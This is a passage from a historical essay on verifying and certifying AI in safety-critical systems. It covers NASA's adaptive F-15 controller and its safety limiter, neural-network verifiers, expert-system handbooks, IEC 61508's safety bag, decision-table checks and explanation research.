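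The aircraft's computers used a simplified model of the F-15 to work out how to move its control surfaces. If one of the two horizontal tail surfaces jams, that model is wrong. Pulling back on the stick then produces about half the expected pitching force and makes the aircraft roll. The neural network was meant to learn from the difference between the intended and actual responses and add a correction.

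DO-178B, the standard the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used for airborne software, required a program to behave in service as it had during testing. The F-15's learning rule could change its neural network's weights 80 times a second, so after one minute the software could be 4,800 adjustments away from the version testers had approved.

Jacklin and colleagues point out that a learning program given the same inputs and starting weights will always behave the same way. The difficulty is that a pilot may have to restart it in flight, under conditions that nobody can reproduce exactly. Engineers then need to know whether the learning will arrive at good weights, whether it will do so within seconds, and whether it will remain stable on the way.

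None of these is easy to guarantee. A typical learning procedure makes small changes that reduce the error, and it can settle on weights that no small change would improve, even though much better ones exist. Once the controller works well, its commands hardly vary, and most of the remaining variation in the measurements is sensor noise, from which the procedure may learn a false model of the aircraft. Raising the learning rate speeds up learning but can make the weights oscillate.

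The F-15's designers had a mathematical proof that its errors and neural network weights would stay within some bound. According to Jacklin and colleagues, proofs of this kind don't let engineers calculate the bound or how long the system takes to reach it. Engineers therefore can't use such a proof to determine whether the aircraft would stay intact.

### Two pilots and the same software

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report flights from early 2006. The three networks were tiny, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft while the computer held the left tail surface fixed to simulate a jam. They rated the aircraft's handling on a scale where lower numbers are better and anything below 4 is in the best category. Without the simulated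 jam, both rated precise tracking at 2.

| Position of jammed surface, relative to trim | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| −2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| −4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Learning did not consistently improve handling. Pitch control generally got better, but in two of Pilot B's three flights the aircraft began to rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it. Pilot A, with the same software and failures, did not have this problem in this task. Without learning, the aircraft handled almost identically in all three jammed positions, so the difference probably came from what the networks had learned during each flight.

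Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight in the pitch network. A larger value for one of the roll weights would have cancelled the effect, but a safeguard prevented the roll network from learning it. The designers had set the networks to ignore errors below a threshold so they wouldn't keep adjusting to trivial ones, and the rocking was too small to reach it. Lowering the threshold would have made the system more sensitive to noise.

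The result illustrates the assurance problem well, although two pilots and a few flights can't show how often it would occur. A pilot's habits affect the errors the network learns from, so a test with one pilot doesn't establish how the controller will behave with another.

### Limits and error bars

Since NASA could not approve the learned weights in advance, it limited the harm they could do. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the safety monitors used for this. They ran on the main flight computers, separately from the network, and returned the aircraft to its conventional controls when something went wrong. The worst case the researchers considered was a network that suddenly commanded a control surface to move as far as it could and stay there.

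The first monitor switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded a fixed limit. In a simulated pitch-up failure, it did so at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft was already turning so fast that the load peaked at about 10.5 g.

The engineers then built a "floating limiter", which puts a slow-moving window around the network's commands. Inside the window, commands can change as quickly as necessary. If the network keeps pushing a command in one direction, the command reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it and signals the network to stop learning. If this continues for a fraction of a second, the limiter switches the network off. With the limiter, the load in the same simulated failure peaked at about 2.3 g.

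The engineers tested the limiter by simulating demanding manoeuvres and inserting the failure half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. The limiter sometimes switched off a network that was working properly, and pilots had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could move. The approach closely resembles Rushby's minimum requirements for expert systems, because the limiter only had to check whether the network's commands were safe, not whether the network had learned well.

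In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann tried to measure how well the network was learning. Their program used the training data and current weights to calculate error bars around the network's output while the aircraft flew. The correct value would lie within the bars 95 percent of the time if the program's assumptions held, including that errors were normally distributed. In simulations of the F-15, the bars widened when a control surface jammed. They were very wide in a case where the aircraft was close to losing stability.

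Engineers could use such a measure to stop and restart learning. However, Jacklin and colleagues note that the program can't detect whether learning has settled on the best available weights or on a poor set. Narrow error bars therefore mean that the network's answer is steady, but it may still be wrong.

### The end of the flight programmes

In April 2007 the F-15 work became part of a larger NASA project with a five-year plan, *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control* (2007). To justify the research, the plan cited at least eight transport-aircraft accidents between 1977 and 2005 that involved serious damage to the airframe or control surfaces and killed 1,114 people. It made verification and validation a separate strand of research because self-modifying software did not fit the usual procedures for certifying aircraft.

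The F-15 flew with three generations of neural-network software, in 1999, 2006 and 2008, and made its last flight on 30 January 2009 (Bosworth 2009, *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project Full Scale Flight Validation*). An F/A-18 replaced it and made a check flight on 18 June 2009 (NASA, *F/A-18 Takes Off on IRAC Project Flight*). Engineers finished testing adaptive controllers on the F/A-18 in January 2011.

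The research therefore continued after its test aircraft was retired and it moved to a new project, whereas EUROVAV ended soon after its European grants did. NASA had a reason to start the next project because it was still interested in damaged aircraft. But even after ten years of flights, Bosworth wrote that only "a sustained research effort" would make adaptive control a practical option for designers. The five-year plan ran only until about 2012.

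### Proofs about networks that have stopped learning

Other researchers studied networks that had finished training, which were easier to check because their weights no longer changed. Civil aircraft engineers had already calculated guaranteed bounds for some simple networks of this kind. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, of the University of Genoa, presented a more general method. It replaced the smooth curve inside each unit of a network with a coarse approximation that was certain to contain it. If the coarse network could never produce an unsafe output, neither could the real one. If the coarse network did produce an unsafe output, the method tested the real network on the same input and refined the approximation if the real output was safe. The method worked for networks with at most about 20 hidden units.

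The field revived in 2017 with Reluplex, by Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford. By then most networks used a simpler unit, called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two states and behaves linearly in each. Standard methods can solve linear problems quickly, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

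Reluplex avoids going through every combination of unit states. It first finds values that satisfy the linear parts of the problem, even if some units' outputs don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and considers a unit's two states separately only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks of 300 units each, built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that most of these networks would never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. They also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete in general, so the worst cases are probably intractable for any method, much as Ginsberg had found for rule bases.

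### How large a network can be

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on what each layer can output. Suppose two units both copy an input *x* between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the simplest method, which bounds each unit separately, allows anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range at *x* = 0.5 narrows the bounds to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow them again. α,β-CROWN tracks linear relationships between units, so it needs far fewer splits.

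The networks in the competition varied enormously in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | regular |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | extended |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | regular |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | regular |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | extended |

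The organisers set these sizes, and a tool could run out of time on any of the problems. The regular track is a better guide to what is practical, because at least half the participants had to vote for each set of problems in it. It suggests that in 2025 tools could handle image classifiers with a few million parameters, and networks with tens of millions when only a few inputs could vary. The transformers, which use the same basic design as modern language models, had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition.

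The properties are also narrow. A typical problem is to check whether a classifier gives the same answer for one image when every pixel changes slightly. A proof covers only that image, and it doesn't show that the original answer was correct.

### Whether the revival built on NASA's work

The revival of research on checking neural networks seems to have started afresh. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Pulina and Tacchella's method, not with NASA's monitors. The teams that Kaulen and colleagues list trace their tools to logic solvers, methods for bounding a program's behaviour and earlier network verifiers, and none mentions the F-15. One tool, NNV, can give a probabilistic guarantee when a network is too large for an exact proof. Gupta and Schumann's error bars had a similar purpose, but NNV's developers use a different statistical method.

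They had little reason to cite the F-15 work, because NASA's problem there was to supervise a network while its weights changed. A Reluplex proof applies to one fixed set of weights and has to be repeated after any further training.

The Remote Agent work is more closely connected to the revival. Havelund and colleagues shrank programs for model checking using the Stanford Validity Checker, a program that determines whether logical formulas are always true. Two of the checker's creators, Clark Barrett and David Dill, later co-wrote Reluplex. There is also some continuity in industry. Rockwell Collins, which had used model checking on its flight guidance system, later became part of Collins Aerospace, which supplied the 2025 competition with networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out.

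## What survived: standards, business rules, ontologies and shared benchmarks

The researchers who checked expert systems left behind official handbooks, contributions to safety standards, and techniques for finding conflicts and missing cases. The handbooks have mostly fallen out of use, but a clause in one of the standards, written with expert systems in mind, still affects where engineers can use neural networks. The techniques lasted longer, usually under other names, in business software and medicine. Shared benchmarks have spread furthest, and they came from speech and language research, which DARPA was funding at the same time.

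### The nuclear and highway handbooks

By 1990 the American nuclear industry was planning how to check expert systems for power plants. *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications* predicted that the rule base would be the hardest part to check and would need new techniques. This work led to NUREG/CR-6316, an eight-volume report that Miller, Hayes and Mirsky (1995) wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute. Lance Miller had earlier proposed testing first for the faults that could do the most harm.

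Miller and colleagues assessed 153 techniques for checking conventional software against 52 types of defect, and tested some newer methods in experiments. The summary volume, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, reports that the conventional techniques worked well on every part of an expert system except the rule base. The Electric Power Research Institute's edition counts at least 21 techniques for each type of conventional defect, so Miller and colleagues gave utilities a way to choose among them based on the system's complexity, the consequences of failure, the stage of development and the part under test.

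The summary volume also extends the guidelines to neural networks, on the grounds that much of any AI system is ordinary code. This is hard to accept, because a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights and not from the ordinary code around them. The weights correspond to the rule base, the one part that the conventional techniques did not fit.

The Commission does not seem to use the report now. Its web page on *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, last reviewed in May 2026, lists five other reports on digital systems from 1993 to 1995 but not this one. The omission doesn't prove anyone withdrew the report. Utilities never had to follow it, since it was a contractor's report.

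The need for guidance has returned. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025), Dennis, a data scientist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that a review for the Commission found 71 regulatory guides with possible gaps where a plant might use AI. Without guidance, Dennis says, neither applicants nor reviewers can easily tell whether an application is complete. Dennis cites earlier studies of machine learning but not the expert-system guidelines. Earlier that year, in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis had called the existing regulations flexible enough to adapt to AI. Both statements can be true, because a regulation can cover AI without specifying what evidence an applicant must provide.

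The Federal Highway Administration's handbook *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995) describes poor testing as a major reason transport agencies were slow to accept expert systems. The handbook's team tested a draft on PAMEX, a system of 327 rules for planning road maintenance. Working mostly with pen and paper, they found programming errors that neither its developers nor its users knew about. They didn't report how many errors they found, and they were testing their own method.

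The handbook's main technique is to divide a rule base into parts that developers can check separately. A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs, for example, has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. If the rules first reduce each group of five inputs to one yes-or-no result and then combine the four results, a developer can check 32 combinations for each group and 16 for the final step, or 144 in all. This works only if the groups affect each other solely through those results, so the handbook also explains how to use the links between rules to find suitable divisions.

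The team planned field tests in several states and a revised edition about a year later. The draft is now an archived PDF that the agency made from the original web pages.

### SAFE-KBS and the certifiers

The European SAFE-KBS project defined a development process for expert systems built into safety-critical equipment, with places for mathematical proof and for the evidence a certifier would need. According to Coenen, its partners included the ship certifier Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the Norwegian firm Computas and a research group at the Italian electricity company ENEL. Computas added a catalogue of design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems.

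At the Oslo symposium, Jeffrey Voas asked whether expert systems were fast enough for safety-critical work. Trevor Bench-Capon, of the University of Liverpool, said that their average speed was often acceptable but the worst cases were the problem. This is awkward for a certifier, who has to know how slow the system can be when an answer is urgent.

The SAFE-KBS process did not become an industry standard, but DNV returned to the subject and in 2023 published a recommended practice for assuring systems that contain AI.

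### Why IEC 61508 discourages AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety equipment in industry, and the standards for cars and railways derive from it. It defines four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the strictest, equipment that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

The standard's table of software techniques lists artificial intelligence for "fault correction". The table marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4, and Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the 2010 edition is neutral about it at level 1. The explanation in the earlier edition, IEC (2000), shows that the committee had expert systems in mind. According to that explanation, AI could help to predict and correct faults because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. One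 of its two references is a 1989 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence and the Design of Expert Systems*. The 2010 edition kept almost the same explanation.

Under the standard, a developer can use a technique marked "not recommended", but must justify it and get the safety assessor's agreement. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) therefore overstates the restriction when it describes AI as previously forbidden in industries that follow the standard.

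Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry even more narrowly. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, a company that assesses safety equipment. They argue that the entry concerns AI that steps in after a fault and changes how the control system works, which would make the system unpredictable. AI that is part of the control system's normal operation is, in their view, a feature rather than a response to a fault.

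On this reading the entry doesn't apply to most neural networks, but they are still hard to approve. Braband and Schäbe would treat an AI program's mistakes like random hardware failures and allow them a share of the permitted failure rate. The developer then has to show that the mistakes are rare enough. Showing this from experience at level 4 would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. The same calculation requires 300 faultless cases to rule out a 1 percent failure rate, a figure IEC also gives for software already in service.

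Since few products could accumulate that many hours, Braband and Schäbe want assessors to analyse the model itself. They demonstrate this on a classifier that sorts objects into two groups using one measurement, whose distribution they assume is known. They call the example academic, and it is far simpler than an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

### The safety bag

IEC 61508 also preserves a technique called the safety bag. A separate computer, programmed to a different specification, monitors the main one and prevents it from putting the equipment in an unsafe state. In IEC's definition, the main computer's actions must be "safe, not necessarily correct". The same principle is behind Rushby's minimum requirements and the limiter on NASA's F-15.

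The standard's reference for the safety bag is a 1980s conference paper about using AI to make software safer. The paper came from work on an Austrian railway interlocking system, which stops signals and points from sending two trains onto the same track. Conventional software controlled the railway, and the monitor, an expert system, checked its commands against a rule base of safety regulations. In their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues list the interlocking as a level 4 system.

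Engineers now tend to reverse the roles and have a simple monitor supervise a neural network. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe an aviation standard for unmanned aircraft in which a monitor hands control to a simpler recovery program if a complex one leaves its safe limits. They warn that a monitor that raises too many false alarms can create new dangers, and that it is difficult to write down every safety rule for vehicles in open surroundings. A railway interlocking is easier to supervise because its designers know all the tracks and signals in advance.

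### The newer documents on AI and safety

In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022), KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation, found no usable guidance on AI in IEC 61508. The revision then under way was not going to add any. A separate group was writing a report to fill the gap, which ISO/IEC published in 2024 as *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, usually called TR 5469.

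Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, working from a draft, explain its three classes of AI technology:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing safety standards, for example by proving its properties.
- Class II: they can't fully meet those standards, but other measures make up for it. A safety bag is one such measure.
- Class III: they can't meet the standards, and the available measures are insufficient.

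Adding a strong enough monitor moves a class III program to class II. The classes therefore describe how well engineers can check or contain a technology in a particular use. They replace a blanket "not recommended" for everything called AI.

A small expert system with fixed rules could reasonably be in class I. Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that standard checking techniques mostly work for AI based on explicit symbols and rules, but do not work for machine learning. The British Standards Institution still catalogues the ISO/IEC report under "Expert systems" and "Knowledge-based systems".

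Ladkin's main complaint is that TR 5469 doesn't fit adaptive controllers like the F-15's. The report describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, perhaps to make a prediction. The F-15's neural network helped to command the control surfaces directly. Ladkin mostly emphasizes the difference between predictions and commands, although the report mentions predictions only as an example. He also makes a better argument, which is that the report places all the AI in the model and treats the algorithm as traditional software, even though the controller is the part that learns in an adaptive aircraft.

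TR 5469 contains no requirements, although Ladkin notes that courts may treat such documents as evidence of good practice. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, these will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that supervise AI, and AI tools used to develop safety functions. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

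IEC 61508 meanwhile remained in use. A supplement, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), gives requirements for using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software, which is what Rushby had wanted for expert systems. Railway standards are changing more cautiously. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a draft amendment that would give examples of AI in areas that aren't safety-critical and clarify that the table of techniques does not strictly apply to support tools.

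### Decision tables in business software

A decision table puts related rules in rows, with a column for each condition and another for the result. In Oslo, Jan Vanthienen of the University of Leuven presented a real use of PROLOGA, his group's program for building and checking such tables. The example was an expert system that advised on managing staff under Spanish social security law. Vanthienen reorganised its rules into a hierarchy of tables, each covering one part of the decision. The hierarchy held each piece of knowledge only once, so nobody could update one copy and forget another.

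Businesses now use a standard format called Decision Model and Notation (DMN), which the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, first published in 2015. The organisations behind it included the University of Leuven and Fair Isaac, which had absorbed the expert-system vendor Neuron Data. Commercial DMN editors commonly check decision tables for overlaps and gaps.

Suppose a shop sets its delivery charge with four invented rules:

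| Rule | Order value | Weight | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 or more | any | free |
| 2 | under £100 | up to 5 kg | £5 |
| 3 | any | over 20 kg | £30 |
| 4 | £50 to £99.99 | over 5 kg, up to 20 kg | £10 |

A program looks for overlaps by comparing each pair of rules. Two rules overlap if their ranges meet in every column. Rules 2 and 3 do not overlap, because no parcel weighs both under 5 kg and over 20 kg. Rules 1 and 3 do, because an order can cost more than £100 and weigh more than 20 kg. For such an order, one rule makes delivery free and the other charges £30.

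To look for gaps, the program divides each column wherever a rule has a boundary. Order value changes at £50 and £100, and weight at 5 kg and 20 kg, which makes three ranges each and nine combinations:

| | Up to 5 kg | Over 5 kg, up to 20 kg | Over 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £50 | 2 | **none** | 3 |
| £50 to £99.99 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| £100 or more | 1 | 1 | **1 and 3** |

The shop has not set a charge for a 10 kg order worth £30. CHECK would have missed this gap, which can be found with essentially the same method the ONCOCIN checker used in 1982, applied to ranges of numbers.

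Whether an overlap is a mistake depends on the type of table. In Oslo, Vanthienen stressed the difference between "single-hit" tables, where only one rule may apply, and "multiple-hit" tables, where several may. He thought researchers often ignored this difference and so judged decision tables unfairly. In DMN, whoever writes a table has to choose a policy for overlaps. Under "unique", the overlap between rules 1 and 3 is an error. Under "first", rule 1 applies and the shop delivers a heavy order free. Under "collect", the table returns both results. The ONCOCIN team had to know how its inference engine treated competing rules before it could interpret a conflict, while a DMN user records that treatment in the table.

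No policy supplies the missing charge. The author can add a default, but this may hide the gap without giving the right answer. The program also cannot detect that £5 should have been £6, so businesses still have to validate their tables with people who know the policy.

### Contradictions in ontologies

An ontology defines the kinds of thing in a subject and how they are related. Bench-Capon gave the first invited talk at the Oslo symposium, on using ontologies to check expert systems. Coenen reports that the delegates returned to the subject repeatedly. One delegate asked whether Bench-Capon's approach would work with ready-made ontologies, such as those used in health care. Bench-Capon thought it would, provided everyone involved accepted the same definitions.

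Health care is now one of the main uses of ontologies. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for medical records, has more than 350,000 concepts, too many for anyone to compare by hand. Programs called reasoners work out which concepts belong under which others, and can detect conflicting definitions. Many ontologies use OWL, a language that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2004.

The method resembles EVA's use of declarations. Take four invented statements:

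- Every ship is a surface vessel.
- Every submarine is a ship.
- Every submarine is an underwater vessel.
- No surface vessel is an underwater vessel.

A reasoner infers from the first two statements that a submarine is a surface vessel. The third makes it an underwater vessel too, and the fourth rules out being both, so nothing can be a submarine. The four statements are consistent as long as no submarines exist, just as Rushby's two rules about *q* were consistent until someone supplied the wrong inputs. Reasoners therefore test separately for classes that can never have a member.

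These programs mostly come from a separate line of research in logic, so their resemblance to EVA does not prove influence. There is at least one personal link through Frank van Harmelen of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who worked on anomaly checks for expert systems in the 1990s and later co-edited the official overview of OWL.

### Checking medical criteria and guidelines

Luis Laita, of the Technical University of Madrid, showed the Oslo delegates a program that used algebra to check rules about medical fitness. It could handle logics with more than two truth values, but the idea is easiest to see with two. Let each variable be 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, and turn each rule into an equation:

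- "IF *p* THEN *q*" becomes *p*(1 − *q*) = 0, which fails only when *p* is true and *q* is false.
- "IF *p* THEN not *q*" becomes *pq* = 0.
- The fact *p* becomes 1 − *p* = 0.

Adding the left-hand sides gives *p* − *pq* + *pq* + 1 − *p*, which is 1. The right-hand sides add up to 0. Since 1 can't equal 0, no set of values satisfies all three equations, and the rules contradict the fact. For larger sets of rules, Laita's program used a standard algebraic procedure, the calculation of a Gröbner basis, to find out whether the equations lead to 1 = 0. (Coenen's account has this test backwards, with a result of 1 meaning that the rules are consistent.)

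Clinical guidelines are harder to check because they also tell doctors what order to do things in and when to stop. From 2001, researchers in a European project called Protocure, including van Harmelen, translated medical guidelines into a formal language and used a theorem prover to test whether they had the intended properties. One was an American guideline for treating jaundice in newborns. Much of the benefit came from the translation, which exposed ambiguous and incomplete instructions before anyone attempted a proof. But translating a guideline took specialists a lot of time, and it has to be done again whenever doctors revise the guideline.

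### Checking a language model's answers against rules

Language models have made it easier to translate written rules into logic. In 2025 Amazon's cloud business began general sales of Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A language model turns the policy into logical rules, which the customer reviews. The service then translates each chatbot answer into the same form, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

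Suppose a company's policy allows parental leave only after a year's employment. If the chatbot tells someone who joined eight months ago that they can take the leave, the solver will find the contradiction. But the solver reasons only about the translation, so if the translator misreads "eight months" as the length of the leave, a valid proof may still give the wrong verdict.

The policy itself also needs checking for conflicts before a solver uses it. In ordinary logic, contradictory statements imply every other statement, so a solver given two conflicting rules about the same employee could confirm any answer. KB-Reducer and EVA were built to find such conflicts.

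### How shared tests brought back speech funding

In common-task evaluation, a funder tests every team it funds on the same task and data set, using the same scoring rule. Speech researchers adopted it after losing their funding. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, published a letter accusing them of relying on untested schemes. In the 1970s DARPA funded a five-year programme to build systems that could understand speech drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary. One system, Harpy, met the target, but the teams had built their systems for different tasks, so nobody could properly compare their scores. DARPA did not fund a successor programme.

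When DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it made shared tests part of the programme. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, acted as a neutral examiner. An early task used spoken questions about naval ships, again with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Each test had the same steps:

1. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts for developing its system.
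2. NIST then sent out new recordings that the teams had not heard.
3. The teams returned their systems' transcripts by a deadline.
4. NIST scored them all with one program and released the results for the teams to compare.

The usual measure was the word error rate, the number of words the system substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show all the ships in the gulf" and the system writes "show old ships in the gulf now", it has substituted "old" for "all", left out "the" and added "now". Three errors in seven spoken words give an error rate of 43 percent.

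The method was in place when Jack Schwartz cut DARPA's spending on expert systems and increased it for speech recognition.

Other fields copied the arrangement. In 1987 a naval laboratory ran the first of a series of tests of how well systems could extract facts from messages, and in 1992 NIST began a yearly evaluation of search systems. Researchers made MNIST from handwritten digits that NIST had collected, and a generation of students trained their first neural networks on it. The ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, applied the same idea to photographs. In 2012 a neural network won with an error rate of about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. That result persuaded many researchers outside the field to take up neural networks.

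Modern benchmarks for language models keep the shared task and the score, but often have no independent examiner. Developers commonly run public tests on their own models and publish the results, and the test questions may have been in the training data. NIST had protected against both problems by using recordings that developers had not heard and setting a common deadline.

### Why benchmarks outlived the rule checkers

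A rule checker's output is useful to hardly anyone except the person who maintains the rules. If a tool finds seven conflicts, an outsider can't tell whether the tool is good or the rule base is bad, and once the developer has fixed the conflicts, there is nothing left to count. In speech recognition, by contrast, a word error rate that falls every year is easy to understand, and a programme manager can show it to a superior who knows nothing about the field.

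The two methods also depended on different customers. Builders of expert systems bought checks, and they stopped when they no longer built those systems or had renamed them. Shared evaluation served funders, who have to justify their spending in every budget round and need evidence most when money is short. The linguist Mark Liberman, who took part in the speech programmes, has similarly argued that shared evaluation allowed DARPA to resume funding the field and to keep funding it.

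This can't be the whole explanation, because a measurement helps a field keep its funding only if it shows progress. ALPAC also compared machine translation with a clear standard, and its results helped end the funding. Speech recognition researchers could report steadily falling error rates. If expert-system researchers had adopted a common test in 1987 and the scores had stayed flat, Schwartz would have had another reason to cut their budget.

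Decision-table checking survived, even though it impressed no funder, because vendors could include it in software that banks and insurers were already buying. The safety bag lasted because IEC put it in a standard that manufacturers had other reasons to follow. A method for finding faults can apparently survive after its grants end if it becomes part of a product or a standard.

Benchmarks do not replace such methods. A delivery system can charge 99 percent of customers correctly and still get every 10 kg order under £50 wrong, which its average score would not reveal. The competition for neural-network verifiers combines the two approaches by scoring the checking tools on shared problems. Participants in the NASA-connected workshop on expert systems had proposed testing rule checkers in a similar way, using rule bases with planted errors.

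## What was lost and had to be worked out again

Decision-table checks survived in commercial software, and the safety bag in a standard. Most other work on assuring expert systems had no product or standard to preserve it. When a research community disperses, its tools and records can disappear, later researchers can overlook its results, and its members can take their experience elsewhere.

The best-documented case is research on explanation, which aimed to let people judge a program's conclusions for themselves. It shrank in the early 1990s and revived in the mid-2010s, when some of the original researchers could still compare the old work with the new.

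### Why a trace does not justify a conclusion

MYCIN's users could ask why it requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. The program responded by translating the rules it was using into English. A trace is a record of the rules or steps a program has run.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) examined the limits of traces in the Digitalis Advisor, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program that helped doctors set doses of a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. If the program asked for a patient's calcium level and the doctor typed "why?", it replied that its goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply was accurate but didn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

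Other traces were more confusing. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the program listed four actions. Three only updated its internal lists. The other set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, which was the main hint that the program was about to lower the dose.

Swartout compares such a program to someone who follows a recipe and bakes a cake without knowing what the baking powder does. The programmer needs medical reasons to write the rules but leaves them out of the program, because the computer can run the rules without them. Translating the trace into better English therefore can't recover those reasons.

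In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which a trace could show. Others asked why its advice made sense, or what its questions meant. When the program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, one person wondered whether "stable" included function that was abnormal but not changing.

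XPLAIN was Swartout's answer to the questions about reasons. It kept the reasons by having another program write the Digitalis Advisor:

1. A developer enters medical facts. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation.
2. The developer also enters general principles of treatment. One is to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangerous effects.
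3. The program-writer searches the facts for conditions that fit the principle. It finds high calcium and low potassium, and writes a check for each.
4. It records which facts and which principle led to each check.

When a doctor asks why the system requests the potassium level, it looks up this record and describes the link from low potassium to ventricular fibrillation. If the doctor then asks about calcium, it gives a shorter answer and points out the similarity to potassium. Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major portions of the Digitalis Advisor, but it still could not clear up confusion about what a question meant.

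William Clancey met the same problem at Stanford while trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 7. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. The rule was correct because tetracycline can permanently discolour growing teeth. MYCIN could only repeat the rule, whereas a doctor who knows the reason for it can decide to accept the risk when a child's life is in danger.

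In 1981 Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, took apart a more complicated rule, which they had simplified for illustration: IF the infection is meningitis AND it is bacterial AND only circumstantial evidence is available AND the patient is at least 17 AND the patient is an alcoholic, THEN the cause may be a bacterium called diplococcus. They found several pieces of knowledge that the rule used but did not state:

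- The conditions run from the general diagnosis to the specific one, because that is the order in which MYCIN investigates a disease.
- The age condition comes before alcoholism so that the program never asks whether a child is an alcoholic. The ONCOCIN checker would have treated the two orders as the same rule.
- A matching rule gives alcoholism less weight when laboratory evidence is available. The same principle was built into 40 pairs of rules, but MYCIN had no statement of it.
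- Alcoholism matters because alcoholics may breathe in their own secretions, which carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs.

A developer who wanted to change the principle about laboratory evidence would have had to find all 40 pairs. NEOMYCIN, the system that Clancey and Letsinger built to replace MYCIN for teaching, stored disease categories, causes, everyday facts and diagnostic strategy separately. If two possible diagnoses differed in how the disease develops, one strategy rule made NEOMYCIN ask a question that would distinguish between them. The system could therefore explain why it asked a question by describing the strategy behind it.

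In the 1970s Clancey thought of a justification as objective evidence that a rule was correct. By 1993 he thought of it more cautiously, as a record of why the designers had chosen the rule, including what had been wrong with earlier versions. XPLAIN's justifications can't establish that its advice is correct either, because if a developer enters a false medical fact, the system will produce a clear and convincing justification for bad advice.

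### How much the revival used

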